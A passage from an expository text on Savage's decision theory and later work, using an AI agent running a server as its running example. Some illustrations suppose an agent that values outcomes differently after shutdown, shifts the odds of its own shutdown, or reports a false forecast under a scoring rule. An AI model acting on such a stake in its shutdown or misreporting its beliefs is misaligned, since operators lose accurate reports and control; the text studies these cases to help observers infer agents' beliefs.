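Let c₁ be the better constant act and c₀ the worse one, with utilities 1 and 0. Bets between these two prizes determine the agent's probabilities, as in Savage's proof. For any act f that is no better than c₁ and no worse than c₀, there is an event E such that the agent is indifferent between f and a bet that yields c₁ if E occurs and c₀ otherwise. The utility U(f) is the probability of E.

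If f is better than c₁, there is an event E such that the agent is indifferent between c₁ for certain and a gamble that yields f if E occurs and c₀ otherwise. The utility of f is then 1/P(E). A similar comparison gives a negative utility to any act worse than c₀.

To find the utility of a single consequence x, let D be a set of states with positive probability in which x can occur. The utility of x in D is

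u(D, x) = U(x in D, c₀ elsewhere) / P(D).

In the overnight example, let c₁ be "the service runs under human operators and the agent is gone" and let c₀ be "the service is down and the agent is gone". The agent can bring about either consequence in both columns. It gets c₁ by handing over, and could get c₀ by breaking the server this evening and then shutting itself down. Carrying on is the kind of act the formula uses, since it leaves the agent running the service in the first column and yields c₀ in the second.

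Suppose the agent is indifferent between carrying on and a bet with a 0.99 chance of c₁ and a 0.01 chance of c₀. Carrying on then has utility 0.99, and still running the service has utility 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. Handing over has utility 1, so the agent should hand over, although it would rather still be running the service in the morning. The agent can work this out without ranking any impossible act. It could even carry out the bet by drawing a random number and then either handing over or breaking the server.

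The restriction to simple acts excludes some acts that Savage wanted to include, such as a payment that can take any value in a continuous range. Gaifman and Liu extend their method to some acts with an infinite list of consequences, but they don't think human decisions require even these acts.

Each utility now also applies to a consequence in a particular set of states, so two acts may offer the same prize with the same probability and still not be equally good if they offer it in different states. This is more realistic for an agent that cares about the circumstances in which something happens, but a designer may have to specify many more utilities.

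### Consequences that can occur without the agent

The method still requires two consequences that are possible in every state. Gaifman and Liu cite Peter Fishburn's 1970 point that two states may have no possible consequence in common. In that case, every constant act would require a miracle.

An agent that might be erased can have two constant acts only if both consequences can occur without it. In the overnight example, the agent is gone in both c₁ and c₀. It must also prefer c₁ to c₀ in each column, so it must want the service to keep running whether or not the update would have spared it. This is true of an agent that cares about the service for its own sake. (Whether c₁ is worth as much in one column as in the other is a further question, which affects what we can infer about the agent's beliefs.)

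By contrast, suppose the agent cares only about what happens while it is running. It is then indifferent between c₁ and c₀. No other pair of consequences meets the theorem's requirement either, because the agent is gone in every consequence possible in the second column and values all of these equally. So Gaifman and Liu's theorem doesn't apply.

If we consider only possible acts, the second column is also a null event for this agent, because nothing that could happen there affects its preferences. Savage's theory would give that column probability zero. The agent could fully expect the update to erase it and still make the same choices as an agent certain to survive. Savage's full set of acts avoids this because it includes acts that let the agent survive in the second column, but those acts again require a miracle. A designer can avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal that does not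 depend on its own survival.

### Events the agent can describe

Savage treats every set of states as an event, but his proof needs only a σ-algebra of events. This is a collection that contains, for each of its events, the event that it doesn't occur, and for any finite or infinite sequence of its events, the event that at least one of them occurs. Savage found the requirement odd, because he didn't insist that probabilities add up over infinitely many events, but he saw no way to do without it.

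Savage needed infinite unions to divide an event into two equally probable halves. He first divides the event into two roughly equal parts and a remainder. He then adds pieces of the remainder to each part, so the remainder gets smaller at every step. Because the remainder may never disappear completely, he takes the union of the infinitely many pieces on each side.

Infinite unions can add events with new probabilities. For example, no event that depends on a fixed number of tosses of a fair coin has a probability of exactly 1/3. But the first head comes on an even-numbered toss with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. This event is a union of infinitely many simpler ones, such as "the first head comes on the second toss".

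Gaifman and Liu prove that Savage's theorem for probabilities holds without the σ-algebra. They keep track of many remainders at once in a branching tree of divisions, instead of removing them. The resulting probability is still unique. There may be no event with a probability of exactly 1/3, but there are events with probabilities as close to 1/3 as anyone needs. For example, a set of 341 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of about 0.3330. Gaifman and Liu show that such approximations are enough to derive utilities.

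This makes the theory more suitable for a program. Savage's assumptions require uncountably many events, meaning that no numbered list could include them all. A numbered list could include every finite description, so most of these events have no description that a program could store. Gaifman and Liu need only countably many events, which they build from a series of finite models, each more detailed than the last. A program could use one of these models and switch to a more detailed one when necessary.

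### An act that ties with a better one

Savage's full set of acts causes a problem even for an agent that can imagine every act in it. In 2026 the decision theorist Shuo Li published *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The post sketches proofs by Li and Jingni Yang and links to a full version. Their main result is that when every set of states is an event, any agent that satisfies all seven postulates is indifferent between some act and another that is never worse and is strictly better throughout an event with positive probability.

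Suppose the server has a hidden fault that will appear on day 1, day 2 or some later day, and let state n be "the fault appears on day n". P6 implies that each state has probability zero, because in Savage's theory any event with positive probability can be divided into two equally probable parts, and a single state can't be divided. Yet the fault is certain to appear on some day, so the states together have probability 1. Savage's theory allows this because it requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events.

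*Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) describes a probability of this kind. The construction makes the numbers from 1 to n equally likely, then lets n grow without limit. The even numbers get probability 1/2, the multiples of seven get 1/7, and any finite set of numbers gets 0. An agent with these beliefs is certain that the fault will appear one day, but for any given day, it is also certain that the fault will appear later.

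Let f be an act that pays 1/n dollars in state n, and let g be an act that pays nothing. Suppose each dollar is worth 1 unit of utility. The agent gets more from f than from g in every state. Pick any positive whole number k. The first k states have probability zero, so they contribute nothing to the expected utility of f, and in all the other states f pays less than 1/k. The expected utility of f is therefore at most 1/k. This is true for every k, so the expected utility of f must be 0, the same as that of g, and the agent is indifferent between them.

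This is consistent with the earlier argument that anyone who accepts P2 and P3 must accept dominance reasoning, and with the result in Baccelli and Hartmann's *The Sure-Thing Principle* that each of these postulates is equivalent to a dominance condition. In the earlier argument, we changed one act into another a column at a time, and at least one of the columns was not null. Here each individual column is null, so changing one makes no difference to the agent, and no finite number of changes turns f into g.

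### Conditions and precedents

Li and Yang's result needs an infinite set of states, which P5 and P6 already guarantee. It also needs a continuous range of consequences, such as every amount between zero and one dollar, because the acts that tie must involve infinitely many different payoffs.

If the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the proof needs no further assumption. If there are too many states to number, as when the states are all the infinite sequences of coin tosses, the proof also assumes the axiom of constructibility. This axiom says, roughly, that every set can be built up in stages using explicit definitions. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it.

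Stinchcombe finds much older examples of such ties in a 1962 paper by Adams and a 1983 paper by Seidenfeld and Schervish. In *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (1993), Wakker showed that they are common. Strict stochastic dominance means preferring an act that gives a better overall distribution of outcomes. He showed that Savage's axioms imply violations of it whenever the possible utilities include a whole interval and the probability is, loosely speaking, "constructive". He also gave an example in which an agent would exchange an act for one that is certain to turn out worse.

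Li presents the new result as stronger because it applies to every preference that satisfies the postulates, not just to chosen examples. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the same construction but emphasizes that it is conditional. Adding an explicit dominance axiom or suitably restricting the states, acts or consequences prevents the construction.

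### How much the tie matters

Wakker shows that Savage's axioms never allow the agent to strictly prefer the worse act. Stinchcombe points out that very little is at stake, because for any positive sum, the probability that f pays more than that sum is zero. Still, an indifferent agent has no reason to refuse to exchange f for g, and if it makes the exchange, it is certain to end up with less.

Stinchcombe thinks a related problem, also from Adams, is more serious. Suppose an agent gives state 1 probability 1/4, state 2 probability 1/8, state 3 probability 1/16, and so on. These probabilities add to 1/2. The agent spreads the other half evenly over all the states, so that no single state gets any of it. Someone offers the agent one bet for each state. The first bet pays $0.25 whatever happens, but costs the agent $0.75 if state 1 is true. Its expected value is $0.25 − 1/4 × $0.75 = $0.0625,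 so the agent accepts. Each later bet pays half as much as the one before, costs $0.75 if its own state is true, and also has a positive expected value. If the agent accepts them all, it receives $0.50 in total. But exactly one state is true, so it also pays $0.75 and loses $0.25 overall, whichever state that is.

In this version, single states have positive probability, which P6 forbids, but Stinchcombe says the example can be rebuilt without this feature. A real agent is still safe, because any finite number of these bets has a positive expected value and nobody can finish making infinitely many.

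Li describes the implications for AI as speculative and says the result does not show that expected utility theory is wrong. Manifund's *Three impossibility theorems for behavioral AI alignment*, a funding proposal that includes the result, makes the much stronger claim that the case for aligning AI systems through their behavior collapses. A tie between acts with infinitely many payoffs is not enough to support that conclusion.

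### Requiring countable additivity

The usual way to prevent these ties is to require countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. If f is never worse than g and is better throughout an event with positive probability, that event can be divided into parts where the difference in utility is more than 1, between 1/2 and 1, between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on. Under countable additivity, at least one of these parts must have positive probability, so f has the higher expected utility. Pawitan and Lee report that Villegas obtained countable additivity in 1964 by adding a continuity condition to Savage's axioms.

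In the example of the hidden fault, countable additivity conflicts with P6. Under P6, each day has probability zero, so countable additivity makes the total zero, but it has to be 1. To satisfy both requirements, a designer needs uncountably many states, such as all infinite sequences of coin tosses. The probability of some sets of those states may then be undefined (under the axiom of constructibility, some must be). The theory can't evaluate an act whose payoff depends on such a set.

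Stinchcombe accepts the same drawback in his own solution, which is to add states to the list. He thinks the original list leaves out possibilities with positive probability. For the hidden fault, an added state would place the fault beyond every numbered day. In that state, f and g both pay nothing. On the longer list, f is better than g only in states that together have probability zero, so the agent is right to be indifferent.

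Savage knew of no argument that rationality requires countable additivity. Countable additivity also rules out beliefs that he and others found natural. For example, a person who knows only that someone has picked a whole number may want to treat all the numbers alike, but countable additivity requires some finite set of numbers to have a total probability of at least 99%. Pawitan and Lee nevertheless consider the loss of countable additivity serious, and Liu (2019), in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism*, finds Savage's reason for not requiring it inconclusive.

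### What a finite machine gives up

A finite machine may avoid the tie because it can't distinguish infinitely many payoffs. Suppose it rounds every payoff to the nearest tenth of a cent. Then 1/n dollars counts as zero in every state after the 2,000th. So f is then better than g in at most 2,000 states, which together have probability zero, and the agent isn't overlooking anything it cares about. Wakker proves that the problem can't arise for acts with finitely many outcomes.

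Limiting the number of consequences is a minor restriction for the machine. As Dietrich notes, Savage's axioms allow as few as two consequences. The limit excludes only acts with an unlimited range of payoffs, such as a payment for every day the server stays up, however long that is.

Limiting the number of states causes a bigger problem, because P6 then fails and the agent's preferences may not determine its probabilities. If the only states are "sound" and "faulty", a preference for betting on "sound" shows only that the agent gives it a probability of more than 1/2. An agent that is indifferent between the two bets is an exception, as Gaifman and Liu mention, because it must give each state a probability of exactly 1/2.

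There may even be no probability that fits a given ranking of events. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg ranked the events formed from five states in a way that obeys the standard rules for "more probable than" but matches no numerical probabilities. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) therefore treats Savage's requirement of many fine-grained events as a structural assumption rather than a demand of rationality. It suggests looking for a different assumption that would give unique probabilities even with finitely many states.

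For a designer, the better compromise is to limit the consequences and leave the list of events open, so that the agent can always consider another coin toss. Gaifman and Liu's theorem covers this case if the agent has two suitable constant acts. But such an agent no longer has preferences over every function from states to consequences. Li argues that without those preferences, nobody can claim that consistency determines how an agent must rank all possible strategies.

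## Inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices

If an agent satisfies all seven postulates and ranks every act that Savage's proof requires, an observer can calculate P from its preferences. But P is unique only if a consequence is worth the same to the agent in every state. Without that assumption, the same choices fit almost any probabilities, so an engineer who wants to know how likely the agent considers a crash can't rely on P for the answer.

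### Rescaling probabilities and utilities

Let P be above zero in every state, and let Q be any other probability of which this is also true. In each state s, multiply the utility of every consequence by P(s)/Q(s). The result is a utility that depends on the state as well as on the consequence:

v(x, s) = u(x) P(s)/Q(s).

The expected utility of an act f, calculated with Q and v, is then

Σ Q(s) v(f(s), s) = Σ Q(s) (P(s)/Q(s)) u(f(s)) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)).

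Q(s) cancels, so every act has the same expected utility as before and the agent makes the same choices. In the update example, we can replace the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.5 and 0.5 if we multiply the utilities in the first column by 1.6 and those in the second by 0.4.

| Act | Update sound (0.5) | Update faulty (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 16 | −8 | 4 |
| Test first | 11.2 | 2 | 6.6 |

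Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that an observer could use this method to attribute equal probabilities to all agents that obey the postulates, however differently they behave. He discusses the theorem as if it allowed a finite list of states, which makes the point easier to see. If an agent doesn't care what happens in some state, the observer can't even be sure that the agent gives it zero probability. The agent may consider the state impossible, or it may value every outcome there equally, like the agent that cared only about what happened while it was running. If what happens in a state does affect the agent's preferences, we can conclude only that the agent gives that state a probability above zero.

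An agent's choices reveal more about its utilities than about its beliefs. Rescaling the utilities in any non-null state preserves the order of the consequences and the relative sizes of the utility differences between them. An observer can therefore learn how the agent compares outcomes within a state, but not how likely the agent considers that state.

Watching the agent learn doesn't help identify its beliefs, as *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (Karni, 2007) shows. Suppose the agent sees a warning that is twice as likely if the update is faulty. Bayesian updating raises the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 1/3 in the original table and from 0.5 to 2/3 in the rescaled one. Deploying is now worth 0 in both tables, while testing is worth about 6.33 in the original and 5.07 in the rescaled one. Every total in the rescaled table is now 0.8 times the original,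 so the agent would still choose the same acts under either table.

### An agent that discounts credits after shutdown

Suppose an agent earns computing credits for a project and assigns a probability of 0.5 to its operators shutting it down tonight. If they do, the project will keep the credits, but the agent would value each one only a quarter as much, because it expects its successor to waste most of them.

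An observer offers the agent a ticket that pays 100 credits if the shutdown happens. At a price of 20, the agent would gain 80 credits in the event of a shutdown, which it values at 20, and would otherwise lose 20. The two cases are equally likely, so 20 is its fair price. The observer concludes that the agent's probability of shutdown is 0.2. The general calculation is

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2.

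The agent violates none of Savage's postulates, because it bets exactly like an agent that fits his theory, gives shutdown a probability of 0.2, and values credits equally whether or not it is shut down.

### Aumann's letter to Savage

The mathematician Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), which the economist Jacques Drèze published along with Savage's reply. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Baccelli develops the example from the letters. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome to find out how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. But money may not have the same value to him if she dies.

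Baccelli considers four ways in which Mr. Smith might react to her death. In each case, x dollars have utility x if she lives.

| Mr. Smith's reaction to her death | Utility of x dollars if she dies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √x | His bets violate P4 |
| He gives up worldly things | −x | His bets violate P3 |
| Nothing matters to him anymore | the same for every x | He satisfies the postulates, but bets as if her death were impossible |
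| He enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | He satisfies the postulates, but bets as if her death were less likely than he thinks |

Caution violates P4 because it makes his choice of bet depend on the size of the prize. Suppose he thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, and he can bet either on its failure or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can occur only if his wife lives. For a prize of $100, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the other bet. For a prize of $9, they are worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he bets on failure.

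The postulates detect only the first two reactions. In the fourth case, if he again thinks success and failure are equally likely, his bets imply a probability of 1/3 for failure. His wife might rely on that figure to decide whether to have the operation.

Savage replied that the example misdescribes the consequences, because Mr. Smith receiving $50 with his wife alive is a different consequence from his receiving $50 with her dead. Savage had dealt with the picnic in the same way.

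### Two currencies and the small-world puzzle

It isn't always clear which consequences have a constant value across states. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with bets that pay in two currencies, where each state is a different exchange rate. Baccelli gives a two-state version in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019).

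For example, suppose a dollar exchanges for one euro in state A and two euros in state B. An agent is indifferent between receiving $1 if A is true and $1 if B is true. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value concludes that the states are equally likely. But in euros, the agent is indifferent between one euro if A is true and two euros if B is true. An observer who assumes that euros have a constant value concludes that A has probability 2/3.

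Each observer attributes to the agent a utility that is state-independent in the observer's own currency, and Savage's theorem then yields a unique probability for each of them. They disagree because a fixed sum in dollars and a fixed sum in euros can't both keep the same value across the two states. The agent's choices can't be used to tell which observer is right, and it's possible that neither currency has a constant value.

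Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used the same idea to explain Savage's puzzle that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still give different probabilities from the grand world. In their explanation, different acts count as constant in the two worlds, just as they do for the two observers.

The server example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's probability of a fault is 0.2, and credits buy a third as much computing power after a fault because emergency capacity is expensive. In a small world that counts only credits, "100 credits" is treated as the same consequence whether or not there is a fault. The agent then bets as if it gave "sound" a weight of 0.8 and "faulty" a weight of 0.2/3, so its probability of a fault appears to be 1/13, or about 0.077. If the small world counts computing power instead, the inferred probability is 0.2.

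An engineer could make a serious mistake by using the smaller figure, 1/13, for her own decision. With the utilities in the original update table, deploying is better than testing when the probability of a fault is below about 0.107. At 1/13, deploying appears to be worth 7.7 and testing 6.8, so she would deploy. At 0.2, deploying is worth 4 and testing 6.6, so testing is better.

### Describing consequences more finely

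Savage's reply to Aumann suggests a remedy, which is to treat "100 credits after shutdown" and "100 credits while still running" as different consequences, with utilities 25 and 100. Each consequence then has a single utility, and the formula works with the agent's true probability of 0.5.

Adding the state to each prize's description repairs the description but makes the agent's probabilities, P, harder to measure. Savage's method compares bets that offer the same prize in different states, and now no prize can occur in more than one state. A constant act, which gives the same prize in every state, would have to deliver "100 credits after shutdown" even in the state where the agent is still running. Baccelli objects that the remedy creates infinitely many impossible acts of this kind. He also thinks it excludes too much, because economists who study insurance need to represent people who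 value money differently when they are ill.

Gaifman and Liu's method, which needs only two constant acts, doesn't avoid the problem. In the overnight example, the two consequences were that the service runs or is down, in both cases without the agent. Bets between them reveal the agent's probabilities only if keeping the service running is worth the same in both columns. Suppose it is worth twice as much when the update is of the kind that erases the agent, because such updates also make the service harder to restart. An agent that gives erasure a probability of 0.1 will then bet as if the probability were 0.2/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.18.

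The observer needs two consequences that can occur in every state and differ in value by the same amount in each. Describing consequences more finely may help her find such a pair, for example by counting computing power instead of credits. But to tell that she has found one, she has to know something about the agent besides its choices.

### Bets on events the agent can influence

So far the agent could not affect the events it was betting on. When it can, economists speak of moral hazard, a term from insurance. A homeowner with generous fire insurance may become careless, which makes a fire more likely than the insurer calculated.

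Suppose an agent succeeds at a job with probability 0.6. Extra effort raises the probability to 0.9 but subtracts 0.2 from the agent's utility. An observer sees only how much the agent values bets on the job.

A bet that pays 1 unit for success is worth 0.6 without the effort and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 with it, so the agent makes the effort and values the bet at 0.7. A bet that pays 1 unit for failure is worth 0.4 without the effort and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 with it, so the agent doesn't make the effort and values the bet at 0.4. The two values add up to 1.1, so they can't be the probabilities of success and failure, which must add up to 1.

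The size of the prize also matters. If success pays only half a unit, effort adds 0.15 to the value of the bet and costs 0.2, so the agent makes no effort and the bet is worth 0.3. If success pays 10 units, the bet is worth 8.8. As the prize rises from half a unit to 1 unit to 10, the bet's value per unit of prize rises from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.88, although the agent's beliefs about its abilities haven't changed.

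This can violate P4, which requires that the size of the prize not change which of two events an agent prefers to bet on. For a prize of 1 unit, the agent would rather bet on the job, which is worth 0.7, than on an event with a fixed probability of 0.65, which is worth 0.65. For half a unit, it would rather bet on the other event, which is worth 0.325, than on the job, which is worth 0.3.

### Influence within Savage's framework

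Many decision theorists conclude that Savage's framework doesn't apply when an agent can influence the states. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that this is too strong. He keeps Savage's states, consequences and acts but changes the postulates and the formula. His agent influences events through actions that cost nothing and that the observer cannot see. Each action gives the events different probabilities, and the agent picks the best one for the bet it holds. The value of a bet f is therefore

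V(f) = max Σ π(s) u(f(s)),

where the maximum is over all the probabilities π that the agent can bring about.

When the agent loses nothing by influencing events, P4 holds, because the agent always ranks events by the highest probability it can give each one. But the agent typically violates P2. In Baccelli's example, a manager decides whether her own employee is promoted but has no influence over a stranger's promotion, which she considers 50% likely. The table shows four bets in dollars, and its last column assumes that utility is proportional to money.

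| Bet | Both promoted | Only the stranger | Only her employee | Neither | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| g | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| f′ | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| g′ | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 75 |

If she holds f, she promotes her employee and gets 50 or 40 with equal probability. If she holds g′, she doesn't promote him and gets 50 or 100. She prefers f to g but g′ to f′. Yet f and g have the same payoffs as each other whenever the stranger isn't promoted, and so do f′ and g′. According to P2, changing those shared payoffs should not affect her preference.

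Her preferences are still orderly. A theory by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler describes a cautious agent that considers several probabilities and values each bet by the lowest expected utility any of them gives. Baccelli's formula replaces the lowest with the highest. He reverses one axiom in an existing set for the cautious agent to obtain axioms for an agent with free influence. He concludes that moral hazard can be compatible with Savage's framework, at least if the aim is to describe an agent's bets.

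This doesn't show that Savage's own formula gives good advice to an agent that affects the states. The observer also can't distinguish an agent that can make events more likely from one that has no influence but assumes the best about every bet, because both make exactly the same bets.

### How influence can reveal beliefs

Moral hazard can also help to solve the problem Aumann raised. Drèze proposed this in 1961 and developed it in a 1987 essay. According to Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008), Drèze's agent may strictly prefer to learn the result of a lottery before it learns the state. Drèze took this as a sign that the agent thinks it can influence the state.

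For example, suppose an agent can freely set a job's probability of success to either 0.6 or 0.9. A fair coin determines whether the agent wins a prize for success or for failure. If the agent sees how the coin landed before choosing, it can choose 0.9 when success wins and 0.6 when failure wins, so it wins with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. If the coin lands only after the job is finished, the agent wins with probability 0.5 whichever it chooses.

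Influence can also show how much a prize is worth in different states. Return to the agent that values credits a quarter as much after shutdown, and suppose it can set the probability of shutdown anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 at no cost. It receives a credits if it keeps running and b credits if it is shut down, and it cares only about the value of these credits. When b/4 is larger than a, it makes shutdown as likely as it can. When b/4 is smaller, it makes shutdown as unlikely as it can. The value of the bet is

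- 0.6 × b/4 + 0.4a = 0.15b + 0.4a if b is more than 4a;
- 0.4 × b/4 + 0.6a = 0.1b + 0.6a if b is less than 4a.

The observer can see how the agent trades one kind of credit for the other, though she can't see it influencing anything. When b is less than 4a, the agent would give up six credits after shutdown for one more while running. When b is more than 4a, it would give up only about 2.7. The rate changes at b = 4a because at that point the agent doesn't care whether the shutdown happens, so four credits after shutdown must be worth one credit before it. This lets her work out the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6.

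Drèze and Aldo Rustichini later claimed that this method identifies an agent's beliefs if and only if the agent thinks it can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli shows that influencing every state is not enough. Suppose there are three states, and the first and third remain equally likely whatever the agent does. The agent might be able to bring about the probabilities (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) or (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). If we halve the probability of the first state and double its utilities, and multiply the probability of the third by 3/2 and its utilities by 2/3, the probabilities become (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), but the agent values every bet exactly as before.

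The method works under a stricter condition. With n states, the agent must be able to bring about n sets of probabilities that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights. The sets (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) satisfy this for two states. In the example with three states, the agent can bring about at most two such sets. Baccelli proves the result for agents with finitely many sets of probabilities, none of which contains a zero. The proof also assumes that the worth of a consequence in a given state doesn't depend on which act the agent chose.

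Baccelli points out that influence isn't necessary either. Suppose the agent has no control over shutdown but thinks its probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over that range. Its rate of exchange also changes at b = 4a, so the observer can again work out the probabilities. But if the agent has a single probability and maximizes expected utility, as Savage recommends, the rate never changes and the observer still can't work out the probability.

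Even when the method works, it may not give the observer the probability she wants. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are probabilities of shutdown given what the agent does to encourage or prevent it. She may want to know how likely shutdown would be without the agent's interference, and its bets don't determine that number. Baccelli's second conclusion is therefore that moral hazard doesn't in general solve the problem of identifying beliefs.

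### Karni's actions, effects and bets

Edi Karni's theory lets the observer see what the agent does to influence events. It replaces Savage's states with effects, such as "the server crashes" and "the server stays up". The agent chooses an action, such as testing or deploying, together with a bet that pays a sum of money for each effect. The action changes the probabilities of the effects, and the bet does not. For an action a and a bet b, the theory calculates

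Σ π(θ; a) u(b(θ); θ),

where the sum runs over the effects θ. It then adjusts the total for any direct cost or benefit of the action.

Karni compares actions that have different costs by using bets that make the agent indifferent among the actions. In the earlier example, effort costs 0.2 and raises the probability of success by 0.3. If success pays 2/3 of a unit more than failure, the expected gain from effort is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, which equals its cost.

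Even an observer who sees the actions can't identify the agent's probabilities from its present choices alone, because she can rescale them as before. Karni proves that evidence can rule out the rescaled alternatives. Suppose the agent can test or deploy. Testing guarantees that the server stays up and earns 6 credits. Deploying leaves a 0.2 probability of a crash and earns 10 credits only if the server stays up. The agent values credits equally whatever happens and has no other reason to favor either action. Deploying is worth 8 credits in expectation and testing 6, so it deploys.

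Suppose an observer thinks the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to a crash if it deploys. To compensate, he multiplies the value of credits by 1.6 when the server stays up and by 0.4 when it crashes. Deploying is again worth 0.5 × 16 = 8. Testing would be worth 9.6, so he multiplies its total by 0.625 to bring it back to 6. His model fits every choice the agent has made so far.

Then the agent sees a warning that is twice as likely before a crash as otherwise. Its probability of a crash if it deploys rises to 1/3, so deploying is worth about 6.67 and the agent still deploys. In the observer's model, that probability rises to 2/3 and deploying is worth only 5.33, so he wrongly predicts that the agent will test. In the rescaled update table, both totals after the warning were 0.8 times the originals, so the ranking stayed the same. Here the observer's total for deploying is 0.8 times the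 true one, but his total for testing is still correct, because the probability of a crash depends on the action.

Karni's theorem requires evidence varied enough that, for every possible rescaling, some observation multiplies the total for one action by a factor below 1 and the total for another by a factor of at least 1. Karni later extended the theory to plans that specify an action and a bet for each observation. He also showed that a mistaken probability can cause practical problems. An insurer who knows a customer's present preferences but not his true beliefs may respond to new information by offering a policy that gives the customer the wrong incentives.

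### Reading an AI system's beliefs

An engineer who only wants to predict which bets an agent will accept doesn't need to separate its probabilities from its utilities, because the product P(s)u(x) is enough. She does need to separate them if she wants to use the agent's forecasts herself, or to know what it will do after she changes its incentives. Suppose she arranges for credits to keep their full value after shutdown. The agent that gave shutdown a probability of 0.5 will now bet at 0.5. An agent that gave it a probability of 0.2 and already valued credits equally with or without shutdown will continue to bet at 0.2. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper, similarly argues that two representations of the same preferences can differ psychologically.

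Paying the agent for accurate forecasts doesn't remove the problem. Under one common rule, an agent that reports a probability r receives 1 − (1 − r)² credits if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. An agent that values credits equally in both cases does best by reporting its true probability. The agent that discounts credits after shutdown maximizes

0.125(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.5(1 − r²),

which is highest at r = 0.2. It therefore reports 0.2 although it believes 0.5. If it could also influence whether the shutdown happened, the payment would give it a reason to make the outcome more predictable.

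One solution is to measure the utilities separately. Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people to rank imaginary lotteries that determine both the prize and the state, with known probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar result in 1990. For the server's agent, the operators could say that a fair coin will decide whether they shut it down. If the agent is indifferent between getting 100 credits if it is shut down and 25 credits if it isn't, then a credit is worth a quarter as much to it after shutdown. Its ordinary bets imply odds of shutdown of 1 to 4. Multiplying by four to correct for the lower value of credits after shutdown gives odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5.

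Baccelli accepts that this method identifies beliefs in most cases but doubts that the rankings are choices in the usual sense. Mr. Smith has to imagine that a lottery decides whether his wife lives, and set aside what he believes about the operation. In the full version of the method, he must also compare lotteries that give her different chances of survival, which nobody could offer him.

The operators of an AI agent could actually toss the coin. The agent would have to believe them, and it would have to value credits after a random shutdown as much as after a deliberate one. The second condition may fail if the agent expects a deliberate shutdown to end the project too. The method also can't recover the probability of shutdown if the agent doesn't care what happens afterward. In that case, it can only show that the agent's values lead it to ignore shutdown, which doesn't necessarily mean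 that the agent considers shutdown impossible.

More recent work tries to do without a prize of constant value. *When No Price Is Right* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2022) develops a theory in which utilities can vary with the state and the agent need not be able to compare every pair of options. Exchange rates are one stated reason for the theory. It suits an agent whose credits may buy different amounts of computing power tomorrow, but an engineer who wants to infer a single probability from the agent's bets still has to find out what the credits are worth to it in each state.

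A designer who writes the probabilities into an agent can read them directly. If the agent is trained, she has to infer them from its choices, and which method she can use depends partly on what she can observe. If the logs record everything the agent does to affect a crash, she can use Karni's theory and check whether her estimates still predict the agent's choices after it gets new evidence. If the agent can affect a crash in ways the logs don't show, the probabilities she infers from its bets for and against a crash may not even add up to 1.

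## Replacing Savage's theory with Jeffrey and Bolker's

Several of the problems so far come from the way Savage divides a decision into acts, states and consequences. He gives acts no probabilities and states no values, and his proof needs acts that would take a miracle to perform. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions. Every proposition the agent considers possible has a probability and a desirability, which measures how good it would be if the proposition were true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and the central theorem.

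### Probability and desirability

"The update is sound", "I will test the update" and "the server crashes" are all propositions, and each corresponds to the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If the agent can consider A and B, it can also consider "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". Such a collection of propositions is called a Boolean algebra. One member, written T, is true in every possible world. Another is true in none, and the agent has no preferences about it.

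The theory assigns two numbers to each proposition A. One is its probability P(A). The other, v(A), is a signed measure, which means that it adds up in the same way as probability but can be negative. If A and B can't both be true, then v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B). The desirability of A is

U(A) = v(A)/P(A).

So v(A) is the desirability of A multiplied by its probability. The desirability of a proposition is therefore an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true.

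We can apply this to the agent that wants more computing power from a cautious operator. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.3 to deploying the update and 0.7 to testing it. The operator grants the compute with probability 0.1 if the agent deploys and 0.9 if it tests.

| Proposition | Probability P | Desirability U | v = P × U |
|---|---|---|---|
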